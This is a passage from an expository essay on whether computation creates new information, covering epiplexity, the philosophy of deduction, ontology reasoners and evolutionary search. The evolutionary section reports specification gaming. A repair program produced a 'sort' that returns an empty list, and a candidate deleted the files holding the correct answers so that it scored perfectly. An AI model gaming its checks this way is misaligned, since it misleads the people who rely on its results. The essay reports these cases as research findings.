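Finzi and colleagues also show which functions cannot have this effect. Suppose a short, fast program reverses a function f. An observer can then find the probability of an output by reversing f and looking up the probability of the input. The total description grows by at most about the length of the reversing program, if the observer also gets the extra time to run it. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise anyone who generates synthetic data to avoid functions that are simple and quick to reverse.

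### Estimates from training curves

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. A network that predicts text or other sequences gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss falls during training, and their simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss.

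Suppose a network's loss starts at 8 bits per token, falls steadily to 3 bits over the first million tokens, and then stays there. The estimated epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final value, a triangle of 2.5 million bits. For a dataset of 10 million tokens, the time-bounded entropy is about 30 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for very simple data, because it falls almost at once.

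Finzi and colleagues call this method heuristic for two reasons. It subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound on anything. It also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could rebuild the network within the time limit.

The more rigorous method trains a second network, the student, on tokens sampled from the first, the teacher. Given the student's current state, the next training token can be reconstructed from a short message, which gets shorter as the student matches the teacher more closely. Together, the messages are enough to rebuild the final student in a known running time. Their total length is roughly the area between the two networks' loss curves. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The simpler estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked the data in a similar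 order across four groups of datasets.

With either method, they train networks of many sizes for different lengths of time. For each computing budget, which covers both training the network and applying it to the data, they keep the network with the smallest total description.

### Three cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new state that depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 256 rules.

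Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used for language models, on three of them. Each example paired a row of 64 cells with the same row 48 steps later, and the network had to predict the later row from the earlier one. The dataset they measured contained 100 million tokens of later rows.

| Rule | New state of a cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
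| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour's state, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | maximal | none |
| 54 | its own state, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | medium | high |

Rule 15 only moves the pattern one place to the right at each step and swaps 0s and 1s. The networks learned it quickly. They made no progress on rule 30, however long they trained. On rule 54, the loss fell slowly as Finzi and colleagues used more computation, because the rows were partly predictable and the networks kept finding regularities.

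An observer who knows the rule and has time to apply it can predict every later row perfectly, so Shannon's measure gives zero in all three cases. The length of the rule cannot explain the results either, since rules 30 and 54 are the same formula with two cells swapped.

### Inference that the generating program never makes

A program can sometimes generate data more easily than anyone can predict them. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in which a reader of a detective novel who can predict the murderer's name before the detective reveals it must have worked out who did it. They add that the novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

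They built two small versions of this. In the first, the program started with a random row of 32 cells, applied rule 30 for four steps, and erased the first h cells of the starting row, with h between 0 and 5. The network had to predict the final row from what remained of the starting row. Its loss settled at h bits for the whole row, the minimum possible because the h erased bits were random. To reach this minimum, the network had to infer the missing cells from the part of the final row it had already received. The computation it needed grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried all 2^h ways of filling the gap and rejected those that did not fit. The estimated epiplexity increased with h, although the generating program only applied the rule and erased some cells.

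The second version used Markov chains, random sequences in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A new random table had one row for each of eight symbols, listing the chances of moving from that symbol to every other. The network received this table with h rows missing, followed by a sequence of 512 symbols. If the current symbol's row was in the table, the network could look up the chances for the next symbol. Otherwise, it had to estimate them from what had followed the current symbol earlier in the sequence.

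When only part of the table was missing, the network learned to look up the probabilities first and to estimate them later, although the program that generated the data never estimated anything. The network's final loss matched the best achievable with both methods. Its epiplexity was higher than when all of the table was present or all of it was missing, because one method was enough in those cases.

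### Predicting rule 54 directly or step by step

Finzi and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting rule 54, this time over 64 steps. One network had to give the final row immediately. The other wrote out the row after every four steps, and the extra rows counted towards its running time and the length of its description.

At small computing budgets, the direct network gave the shorter total description. As Finzi and colleagues increased the budget, its predictions improved and its epiplexity rose. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step network suddenly did better, and both the total description and the epiplexity dropped sharply. Networks that wrote out two, four or eight rows had no advantage over the direct one.

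They suggest that the step-by-step network had enough computation to learn the rule itself and apply it. The direct network could not, so it had to learn a growing collection of shortcuts, such as which patterns travel along the row and what happens when they collide. This explanation is plausible, but they infer it from the curves and describe it as likely.

Here, more computing power led to less structure, much as minimax would make AlphaZero's millions of parameters unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues regard the case as unusual. For text or photographs, the equivalent of the simple rule might be a simulation of the physical world, which would need more computing power than any observer has, so they expect added computing power to reveal more structure in such data.

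### What the proofs and experiments establish

The theorem about pseudorandom generators shows that a computation can increase time-bounded entropy, the unpredictable part. Finzi and colleagues prove much less about epiplexity, the structural part. If one-way functions exist, some sources of n-bit strings have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, which is only about 20 for a million bits. They acknowledge that this is very modest, far below the growth they estimate for some natural data.

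The proof works by counting. The data come from a program with a secret key, and there are too few short models to predict the data well for every possible key, so at least one key must require a longer model. But the program contains the whole key, which is much longer than the epiplexity that the theorem guarantees. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a short program can produce data with more structure than the program itself has. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of an output can exceed the length of the program that produced it, but they have not proved this.

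The evidence for structure that exceeds the generating program therefore comes from the experiments, which use a narrower class of bounded observers than the definition allows. Applying rule 30 for 48 steps to 64 cells takes 3,072 cell updates. A small transformer with 100,000 parameters needs about 200,000 operations per token, or nearly 13 million per row. Any of the budgets would have allowed a few lines of ordinary code to predict every row perfectly. If P can be any program that meets the time limit, as in the definition, then rules 30 and 54 have almost no time-bounded entropy and very little epiplexity. The high values are for transformers that have to learn the rule from examples.

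One of their chess experiments supports the same conclusion. They trained networks on game records in two formats, one with the moves before the final board and one with the board first. The board-first format gave higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. But a simple program can swap the two halves back, so by their own result about reversible functions, the total description length should hardly change. It rose because these networks predict strictly from left to right, and working out the moves from the final board is harder than working out the board from the moves.

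Finzi and colleagues partly allow for this. They note that one can restrict the definition to a particular class of models, or to those that a given training method can reach. They also list the fixed network architecture among their sources of error and expect its effect to be small in most cases, but for the automata it accounts for nearly all the error.

The restricted measure can still be useful, because people do train transformers. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks that had learned from the board-first format solved chess puzzles about as well as the others and were significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead. Whatever extra structure they had learned helped with a task outside their original training. Finzi and colleagues caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee such a benefit, since the structure may be irrelevant to the task.

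### Predictive V-information

In 2020, before epiplexity was introduced, Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed predictive V-information, which also takes the observer's limits into account. V is the family of models the observer can use, and the measure is how much X reduces the average surprise at Y for the best models in V.

If V contains only small image classifiers, an encrypted photograph has practically no V-information about whether it shows a cat. Decrypting it with a fixed key raises the V-information sharply. The mutual information does not change, because with a fixed key each encrypted file determines its photograph. So V-information can increase under processing, which violates the data processing inequality, and showing this does not require pseudorandom generators.

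Finzi and colleagues see two differences between V-information and their own measure. First, V-information limits the computation used to make a prediction with a model but not the computation used to find the model, whereas their time limit covers both. Second, the AlphaZero puzzle was about how much an observer had to learn to predict something, but V-information measures only how predictable it is.

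### Created or only made accessible

A defender of the containment claim can accept all these results and still object to the word "created". In the automaton experiments, the first row and the rule determined every later row. On this view, the computation made information accessible to the observer but did not add any.

Follow-up work lends this some support. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the measure to markets, where a risk model could learn how financial crises unfold from a deterministic simulator. The model sees only the simulated price paths and must find their regularities with its own limited compute. If it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those paths can collapse.

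But code helps only an observer who has time to run it. The designers of AlphaZero had the rules of chess and the training algorithm from the start, but still had to run the training to get a strong player. A person who knows rule 54 but has time for only ten steps will find shortcuts based on its travelling patterns as valuable as someone who has never heard of the rule would.

Finzi and colleagues come close to accepting the objection in another of their examples. The Lorenz equations are three short equations whose solutions are chaotic, so even a tiny error in the starting point soon ruins a forecast. They trained a language model to predict the system's state far into the future. The model did no better with the starting point than without it, but it learned roughly how often the system visits each region, a pattern shaped like a butterfly. They write that nobody can predict this pattern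 from the equations with very limited computation, but that with more it is "merely a consequence".

The two sides agree that an unlimited observer gains nothing from the computation and that a bounded one may gain a great deal. They disagree about whether to call that gain new information, and no experiment will decide that. In practice, the distinction matters most when the information concerns the outside world. A company can train its next model on solutions its current model has worked out, and the next model may learn from them what it could not have worked out from the problems alone. But the next model cannot learn about an event from synthetic text if the event left no trace in the current model, its prompts or anything else that went into that text.

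## Conclusions already implied by the premises

The containment claim is strongest when "contained in" means "follows logically from". A conclusion follows from premises if it is true in every situation where all the premises are true. Every run of a deterministic program corresponds to a deduction of this kind. The premises describe the machine, the program and everything the program receives, each later line describes the machine's next state, and the last line describes what it prints. If every input counts as a premise, the output follows from the premises unless the machine malfunctions.

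A program's inputs can imply what it will print without implying that the output is true. When an image classifier prints "cat", its inputs imply that it prints "cat", but not that the photograph shows a cat. Other programs take statements as inputs and print only statements that follow from them. These programs raise the old question about deduction of how a conclusion can inform anyone if the premises already contain it.

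### The scandal of deduction

In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap proposed measuring the information in a sentence by the possibilities it excludes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, they treated all possibilities as equally likely and gave a sentence s

inf(s) = log 1/p(s)

bits of information, where p(s) is the share of possibilities in which s is true.

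Suppose it is either raining or dry, and a match is either on or off, which makes four possibilities. The premises "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off" leave only one of the four, so they carry 2 bits. The conclusion "the match is off" leaves two and carries 1 bit. The premises already exclude both possibilities that the conclusion excludes.

The conclusion of a valid deduction never excludes a possibility that the premises allow. If it did, the premises could be true while the conclusion was false, and the deduction would be invalid. Logical truths exclude no possibilities, so they carry 0 bits of information.

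The philosopher Carl Hempel wrote in 1945 that Pythagoras's theorem asserts nothing objectively new compared with the postulates of geometry. It may be new only psychologically, to someone who had not noticed that the postulates implied it. *The enduring scandal of deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes the passage at length.

The philosopher C. D. Broad had called the unsolved problems of induction a scandal of philosophy. In 1973, the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka argued that there was an equally disquieting scandal of deduction. If deduction gives us no new information, he asked, what is the point of logic and mathematics? In a passage reprinted in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, he objected that the psychological answer turns a mathematician's work into "intellectual psychoanalysis", a treatment for whatever stops us seeing what we have already asserted.

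Simon remarked that only God can make direct use of tautologies. Much like Hempel, he attributed the novelty of deduced conclusions to human limits. Hintikka wanted an objective measure of that novelty.

### Frege's plants and seeds

Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic, had faced the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He believed that the truths of arithmetic follow from definitions and logic alone, yet also extend our knowledge. He explained that the definitions contain the conclusions as seeds contain plants, not as a house contains its beams. A person can list a house's beams by walking through it, but can't list a plant's parts by inspecting the seed.

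Frege held that conclusions are contained in definitions as plants are in seeds, not as beams are in a house. He had two reasons. First, a fruitful definition draws a new boundary, and nobody can see in advance what will follow from it. Second, a proof often needs several definitions together, so no single definition contains the result.

Frege's own example was a theorem about sequences that he had proved in 1879 from four definitions. If each thing in a sequence has at most one immediate successor, then of any two different things that come after the same starting point, one comes after the other. The definitions explain, among other things, what it means for one thing to follow another in a sequence, but none of them compares two things that both follow a third.

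Frege's comparison of conclusions to plants contained in their seeds gives no way to distinguish between a conclusion one step from the premises and one that takes a century to find. It also fails because a plant takes most of its substance from air and water, while a proof uses only its premises and the rules of logic. A defender of the containment claim could reply that a plant grown from the seed alone would weigh no more than the seed.

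### Surface information and depth information

Hintikka's measure starts from the fact that a sentence does not always show which possibilities it excludes. In *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics*, Hintikka calls some of the possibilities it seems to leave open merely apparent, and we need logical inference to discover that the sentence excludes them. Surface information counts these possibilities as open, while depth information leaves them out.

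An example is a village whose barber, himself a villager, shaves all the villagers who do not shave themselves, and nobody else. Such a village is impossible, because if the barber shaves himself, then he doesn't, and if he doesn't, then he does. The village counts as an apparent possibility until this deduction rules it out. Surface information can therefore grow during a proof, while depth information stays the same.

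Depth information extends Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure to all of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". No program can calculate it for every sentence, and Hintikka thought a measure we cannot calculate is "well-nigh absurd". Surface information is always calculable.

Surface information increases only through steps that introduce new individuals into the argument, such as another villager. Arguments in propositional logic, which depend only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", have no such steps. Their surface and depth information are equal, and Hintikka accepted that these arguments are completely uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi regard this as a drawback, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Hintikka's attempt "technically heroic if ultimately unsuccessful".

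A further objection applies to arguments the theory does cover. In Hintikka's models, reasoners differ in how deeply they can nest "all" and "some". "Everyone has a friend whom nobody likes" has a depth of three. A reasoner competent at depth three counts as already knowing every logical truth of that depth. Jago (2011), in *The Content of Deduction*, imagines a mathematician, Anna, who completes a difficult proof in which no sentence exceeds some depth d. Her success shows that she is competent at depth d, so in the model she already knew the result and learned nothing from proving it.

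### Measuring a deduction by its cost

D'Agostino and Floridi began with the arguments that Hintikka had accepted as trivial. A truth table can settle any question in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false. But n simple sentences have 2^n combinations, which is over a billion billion for 60 sentences. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method is fast in every case. If they are right, an observer with limited computing resources can know all the premises and still have no practical way to find out whether they imply the conclusion.

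D'Agostino and Floridi sort deductions by the suppositions they require. A deduction of depth 0 uses only information that the reasoner actually holds. For example, if the key is in the drawer or the coat, and it isn't in the drawer, then it is in the coat.

Now suppose we know three things: the key is in the drawer or the coat, if it is in the drawer it is in the house, and if it is in the coat it is in the house. It follows that the key is in the house, but no step of depth 0 leads there, because we don't know which place is the right one. We have to suppose something:

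1. Suppose the key is in the drawer. Then it is in the house.
2. Suppose it is not in the drawer. Then it is in the coat, so it is in the house.
3. Either way, it is in the house.

D'Agostino and Floridi call these suppositions virtual information. The premises do not contain them in any sense, and they disappear before the conclusion. This deduction has depth 1. Depth 2 allows one supposition inside another, and so on.

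The time needed to check a deduction of depth k grows no faster than n^(2k+2), where n is the total number of symbols in the premises and conclusion. With n = 1,000, that expression is a million at depth 0, a trillion at depth 1 and a billion billion at depth 2. More can be proved at each level than at the one below, and the limit of the series is full propositional logic, where the bound becomes exponential. On this account, a deduction of depth 0 gives no new information, while deeper ones are informative because the reasoner has to make assumptions that go beyond the given information and later discharge them.

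One of Jago's examples is a problem for this answer. Its premises are p₁, if p₁ then p₂, if p₂ then p₃, and so on, ending with if p₉₉₉,₉₉₉ then p₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀. The conclusion p₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ follows in about a million steps, none of which needs a supposition, so the deduction has depth 0 and counts as uninformative. Yet someone given the premises in a jumbled order would have to do a lot of work to reach the conclusion.

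Jago thinks any sharp line between informative and uninformative deductions will fail. He compares deductions to a row of colour samples that runs from red to yellow, where adjacent samples look the same. He would rank deductions by the length of their shortest proof and leave it vague where the informative ones begin. Panahy (2023), in *Semantic Information and the Complexity of Deduction*, objects that a later version of this approach, by Francesco Berto and Jago, measures only an argument's logical complexity and misses the richness of its subject matter.

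All of them agree that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. They disagree about how to measure the work of deriving the conclusion from the premises, and nobody has found a measure without an obvious counterexample.

### An ontology about parents

Ontology reasoners automatically derive conclusions implied by an ontology's axioms. Most ontologies that support automatic reasoning are written in a description logic, a restricted part of first-order logic in which every question is decidable. The best-known ontology language is OWL, the Web Ontology Language.

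A very small ontology might have three axioms and two facts:

1. If one thing has another as its child, both are persons.
2. A parent is a person who has at least one child.
3. A grandparent is a person who has at least one child who is a parent.
4. Ruth has a child, Omar.
5. Omar has a child, Lena.

In description logic notation, the third definition is Grandparent ≡ Person ⊓ ∃hasChild.Parent. The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃hasChild.Parent is the class of everything with at least one child who is a parent.

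Nobody has stated that Ruth is a grandparent, or even that she is a person, but both follow from the premises. Omar is a person by premises 5 and 1, so he is a parent by 2. Ruth is a person by 4 and 1, and since her child Omar is a parent, she is a grandparent by 3.

Many reasoning programs prove that a conclusion follows from the premises by trying to build a counterexample. To test whether Ruth is a grandparent, the program assumes that she is not and works out what else must hold. It derives both "Ruth is a grandparent" and "Ruth is not a grandparent", so the assumption was false. If an axiom contains an "or", the program tries each alternative, and the assumption fails only if every alternative ends in a contradiction.

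The same method works for whole classes. Every grandparent has a child, so every grandparent is a parent, although no single axiom makes grandparents a subclass of parents.

Now suppose a designer thinks of a family tree as separate generations and adds a fourth axiom, which becomes the sixth statement:

6. Nobody is both a parent and a grandparent.

Premise 6 makes the class of grandparents impossible, although it looks harmless. To check the class, the reasoner sets aside the facts about Ruth and Omar and assumes a single grandparent, x. By 3, x has a child, so by 2, x is a parent. By 6, x is not a parent. This is a contradiction with no alternative left to try, so the reasoner flags the class as unable to have members. With the facts included, Ruth would have to belong to this class, so the reasoner flags the whole ontology as inconsistent.

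The designer wrote all six statements and did not intend them to rule out grandparents. The result was in the inputs if that means they logically implied it, but not if it means the designer foresaw it.

### A fixed vocabulary with infinitely many conclusions

Before the run, this ontology names three classes (Person, Parent and Grandparent), one relation and three individuals. The reasoner never adds new names, such as a class of cousins or a person called Tom, so the inputs also contain every concept used in its conclusions.

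Infinitely many statements nevertheless follow from the premises. Anyone who has a child is a parent, and so is anyone who has a child who has a child. Each added "who has a child" gives a different statement that also follows. The output space is still closed, because the grammar of OWL and the list of names determine in advance which statements are possible.

In practice, reasoners usually report only a finite selection of the implied conclusions, such as which named individuals belong to which named classes and which classes lie inside others. In this example, there are nine yes-or-no questions about membership and six about whether one class lies inside another, so there are at most 2^15 (32,768) possible reports.

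OWL's "open-world assumption" concerns missing facts, not an open output space. If the data lists no child for Lena, many databases would treat her as childless, but an OWL reasoner leaves the question open because she may have unrecorded children. The reasoner also does not assume that two names refer to two people. If we state that Ruth has at most one child and that Omar and Tom are both her children, it concludes that Omar and Tom are the same person instead of reporting an error.

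Under this assumption, the reasoner can be ignorant of many facts, but it cannot make new kinds of statements unless somebody adds a new name.

### Classifying protein phosphatases

Protein phosphatases are enzymes that remove phosphate groups from other proteins. Biologists sort them into families largely by their domains, the distinct functional units of a protein. Wolstencroft, Lord and colleagues (2006) wrote the biologists' criteria into an OWL ontology in *Protein classification using ontology classification*. A receptor tyrosine phosphatase, for example, is a protein with at least one tyrosine phosphatase domain and a section that crosses the cell membrane.

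A separate program searched each protein's sequence for known domains. The reasoner then compared the list of domains with the definitions and assigned the protein to a class. Under the open-world assumption, a protein can satisfy a definition that requires exactly two domains of some type only if its description rules out a third.

Wolstencroft and colleagues tested the system on the genomes of humans and the mould *Aspergillus fumigatus*. They report that the automatic classification matched that of human annotators and sometimes surpassed it. Specialists had already classified the human phosphatases, so agreement on these mainly showed that the ontology captured the specialists' criteria.

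Calcineurin is a phosphatase that differs little from one organism to another, but the mould's version had an extra domain and did not fit the expected definition. Wolstencroft and colleagues then looked at other organisms, found the same extra domain in other disease-causing fungi, and suggested that it has some special function there.

The designers knew the criteria for each family, but not which of the mould's proteins would meet them. The reasoner added the class memberships and exposed the misfit. The extra domain was already in the description it received from the other program. The reasoner had no axioms about disease or evolution, so people had to decide that the misfit was worth following up and come up with the idea of a special function.

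### A finger and an arm

In another case the reasoner's conclusion was false. SNOMED is a medical ontology that health services use to code patients' records. Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn (2007) note in *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* that a reasoner classified amputating a finger as a kind of arm amputation. The ontology had more than 350,000 axioms, so finding the ones responsible by hand would have been very hard. They developed a method to extract small sets of axioms that are enough to produce a given conclusion.

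The problem arose because SNOMED filed the structures of the finger under those of the hand, and those of the hand under those of the arm. This is convenient for injuries, because a finger injury should also count as an arm injury, but it wrongly makes a finger amputation count as an arm amputation.

SNOMED's designers had approved each axiom, and the reasoner combined them correctly. Unlike the axiom that ruled out grandparents, these axioms caused no contradiction, so the reasoner reported no fault. Only someone who knew what an amputation is could see that the conclusion was wrong.

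### Three equations and sixty years

The consequences of short premises can be just as hard to find as those of long ones. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them only state that the order and grouping of terms don't matter. The question stayed open for about sixty years.

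In 1996, William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory used a theorem-proving program called EQP to prove that every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra. The successful search took about eight days and used about 30 megabytes of memory.

McCune knew the equations and what he wanted to prove. Steve Winker had already shown that the answer would be yes if the equations implied any one of several simpler conditions. EQP derived one of these conditions, and people combined it with Winker's work to settle the question. The program produced a chain of equations that mathematicians had failed to find, although the three original equations already implied all of them.

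### How hard ontology reasoning can be

OWL 2, the current version of the language, has several variants that differ in how much they can express. For OWL 2 DL, the most expressive variant in which every question is decidable, reasoning is complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time. In the worst case, the number of steps can grow roughly like 2^(2^n) with the size n of the ontology, even for an imaginary machine that always guesses correctly which alternative to try. That is about 4 billion for n = 5, about 1.8 × 10^19 for n = 6, and about 1.8 × 10^308 for n = 10.

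No method can always quickly determine what an ontology written in OWL 2 DL implies. This is a theorem, whereas the equivalent claim for propositional logic rests on an unproved conjecture. A reasoner would eventually answer any question about what the ontology implies, but not always quickly, so the ontology's author cannot count on knowing what it implies, even with the help of a computer.

Ontologies are seldom this hard in practice, and designers can avoid the problem by using a weaker language. OWL 2 EL permits "and" and "has at least one" but leaves out "or" and general uses of "not". Reasoning time in it grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size. SNOMED mostly fits within these limits, and modern reasoners can sort its several hundred thousand classes in seconds on an ordinary computer.

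With such a language, designers can run the reasoner to obtain all the class relations before they publish the ontology, but they still have to read the results. A reasoner could easily compute the conclusion about the misplaced finger, but someone had to notice it in a list of hundreds of thousands.

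## Evolutionary search and results its designers did not expect

The designer of an evolutionary search writes down a way to score answers, rather than statements as in an ontology, and the program looks for an answer that scores well.

### Loading a van

Suppose a trader has 20 crates, each with a known weight and value, and a van that can carry 100 kg. She wants the most valuable load the van can take. Each crate is either in the van or not, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible loads. An evolutionary algorithm could search them like this:

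1. Encoding: the programmer represents each load as a string of 20 bits, with a 1 for every crate in the van and a 0 for every crate left behind.
2. Starting population: the program makes 50 strings at random.
3. Scoring: the fitness function adds up the values of the crates in the van. A load over 100 kg scores zero.
4. Selection: the program keeps the 10 strings with the highest scores and deletes the other 40.
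5. Variation: the program makes four copies of each survivor and flips each bit of each copy with a probability of 1 in 20. On average, one crate per copy moves in or out of the van.
6. The program returns to step 3 with the survivors and their copies. After 100 rounds it prints the best load it has found.

For example, the search might copy a 96 kg load worth £830 and replace a 12 kg crate with a 15 kg one. If the new 99 kg load is worth £860, it scores higher than its parent, and later copies will be based on it.

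In 100 rounds the program scores about 4,000 loads, or less than 0.4% of the total. It may miss the best one, because it can get stuck on a good load that no small change improves.

| Step | What the designer supplies | What the designer need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | the 20 crates, each in or out | which string is best |
| Starting population | its size and the source of random numbers | which loads come up |
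| Scoring | weights, values, the limit and the penalty | the score of any particular load |
| Selection | how many strings survive | which ones survive |
| Variation | the chance that a bit flips | which flips will help |

Everything in the middle column, together with the random seed, determines the load that the program prints. The encoding also rules out some answers, since no string of 20 bits means "make two trips". But the trader can supply all of this without knowing which load is best.

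She doesn't really need evolution for 20 crates, because a computer can score every possible load in about a second. But 100 crates can be combined into about 1.3 × 10^30 loads, too many for any computer to score.

### Ashby's answer about the chess machine

In 1952 Ashby asked whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, a question that was partly about an old argument for the existence of God. According to the introduction to a reprint of his papers, that argument rests on the supposedly self-evident premise that a machine cannot show more design than its designer put in. Ashby answered that it can, if the designer builds it to use information from its own experience. Its true designer is then both the person who built it and the environment that sends it information.

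In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), Ashby explained how variation and selection could do this. He thought people admire genius for the wrong reason, since "nothing is easier than the generation of new ideas". A child who doodles symbols for long enough will write down a correct equation, along with countless false ones. Ashby calculated that one 13-symbol equation takes about 73 bits to encode. If we read the left and right turns of colliding air molecules as bits, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce that equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. As the child learns mathematics, he becomes more selective and writes fewer equations, leaving out the false ones.

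A machine could therefore take its ideas from any random source, as long as something selects the good ones. Ashby expected a critic to reply that the designer builds the selecting device, so it can select only what he built it to select.

He compared this critic to a medieval engineer who says that no machine can give out more work than a man puts in. A modern stoker keeps a whole factory running by shovelling coal, which is consistent with the law of conservation of energy because most of the energy comes from the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose someone knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, a selection of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits.

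A chess machine's designer can do the same by supplying random variation in how the machine plays and a rule that keeps whatever wins. The designer has to be able to recognise a win but doesn't need to know how to get one. Samuel's checkers program worked partly this way when it randomly changed the losing version's weights.

Ashby had also built a machine on this principle, the homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles failed to settle at the centre, the machine switched to another combination of internal settings. Ashby gave it about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers, and he did not foresee which would bring the needles to rest.

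Ashby's comparisons support much of the containment claim, since the energy was in the coal before the stoker arrived and Green's number was already in the directory. But he argues that a machine's designer supplies only some of its inputs.

### Four searches and what they found

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of evolutionary searches that surprised the researchers who ran them.

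In one of them, Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg or motor. They evolved a large repertoire of gaits in a simulator, so that a damaged robot could quickly find one that still worked. For variety, they classified gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, and had the program search for the fastest gait for every combination. They expected to find no gait for the combination in which no foot touched the ground, but the program found one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement ignored the first few tenths of a second, so it didn't matter how the robot started.

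Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved small programs to follow a trail of nutrients. The programs could sense whether there was food underneath them and when the trail turned, but not where it ended. They gained points for reaching more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. The researchers expected the best programs to go one step too far and take a small penalty. But in one run, a program got a perfect score because it had evolved a counter and stopped after a fixed number of steps, exactly at the end of the trail.

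In a third case, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code and favouring versions that pass more tests. One program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. The researchers expected a working sorting program, but GenProg produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and because of how the test was written, it and the other candidates then received perfect scores.

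In the fourth case, William Punch worked with physicists to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. They hoped to find a new structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The search calculated the energy of each arrangement using the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. It found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

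The elbow-walking robot and the step counter did what the researchers had asked for, in ways they had not thought of. The empty list and the piled-up atoms got high scores without solving the problem. All four results followed from what the researchers had supplied, although the researchers had not expected them.

People can sometimes explain afterwards why a search found one answer rather than another. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved controllers for two-wheeled robots that had to drive towards a light, to see whether evolution would find the textbook design, in which the robot steers with small corrections to the left and right. Evolution often produced robots that spun towards the light in loops. Watson and Ficici analysed the possible settings and found that a very large share produced spinning, while few had the delicate balance that the textbook design needed. A search that starts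 from random settings is more likely to come across a behaviour that many settings produce, just as randomly chosen RNA sequences mostly fold into a small share of the possible structures. Spinning also worked better at high speed and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

These stories show that such surprises can happen, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the searches that produced just what their designers expected. A collection of this kind cannot support Lehman and colleagues' suggestion that surprise may be a universal property of complex evolving systems. They propose a survey of how often researchers are surprised.

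The evidence also depends on researchers' reports of what they expected, because Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations. They add that readers who already know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

### Marks's reply

Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, replied to the collection with an example from his own work. *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!* describes how his team simulated a swarm of prey called Dweebs and a swarm of predators called Bullies, and evolved the Dweebs' behaviour to make their swarm last as long as possible. In the resulting strategy, the Bullies chased a single Dweeb in circles while the other Dweebs huddled in a corner. When the Bullies killed it, another Dweeb took its place after a short period of chaos.

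This self-sacrifice surprised Marks, but he denies that the program was creative, because the strategy was one of the possible solutions his team had programmed into the simulation. He thinks the same is true of the elbow-walking robot, because its programmers wrote the algorithm to explore different gaits and it produced them.

This is a strong argument, because whoever writes the encoding determines which candidates the program can test. Cully's team supplied a simulated body that could rest on its elbows, joints that could move it in that position, and a program that tried many ways of moving them. The robot gained no new part or kind of movement. Someone who had thought harder about its joints might have predicted the gait, and the program would have run the same way. So the surprise came from what the people watching the run had expected, as Lehman and colleagues agree.

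*Evolutionary Informatics*, a set of slides by Marks and the mathematician William Dembski, gives a similar account of engineering design. Engineers create a model with adjustable parameters, choose a measure of how good a design is, and search the possible settings. On this account, an evolved antenna from NASA is one setting of a model that engineers wrote.

Marks says he would call the robot program creative if the robot learned to jump over a chasm as wide as its own body "without any programming whatever". More generally, he holds that a creative machine must pass the Lovelace test by producing a result that its programmer cannot explain.

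A simulated robot with no programming does nothing, so no robot could pass the chasm test. If "programmed in" covers everything the encoding allows, whoever writes the short program that prints every string of n bits has programmed in every essay of that length. Marks is right that the self-sacrificing strategy was among the program's possible outputs from the start, but he had to run the program to learn that it existed or that it was the best one.

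### Active information

Marks has another argument, which doesn't depend on who defined the possible solutions. He says a search that finds one good answer among a million must have had help, and he asks where the help came from. In an essay on this question in *Evolutionary Computation*, he grants that a chess program can outplay its designer and that evolutionary search can produce unexpected and clever results. He thinks the more relevant question is whether a program can generate more information than it is given, and he answers that it can't.

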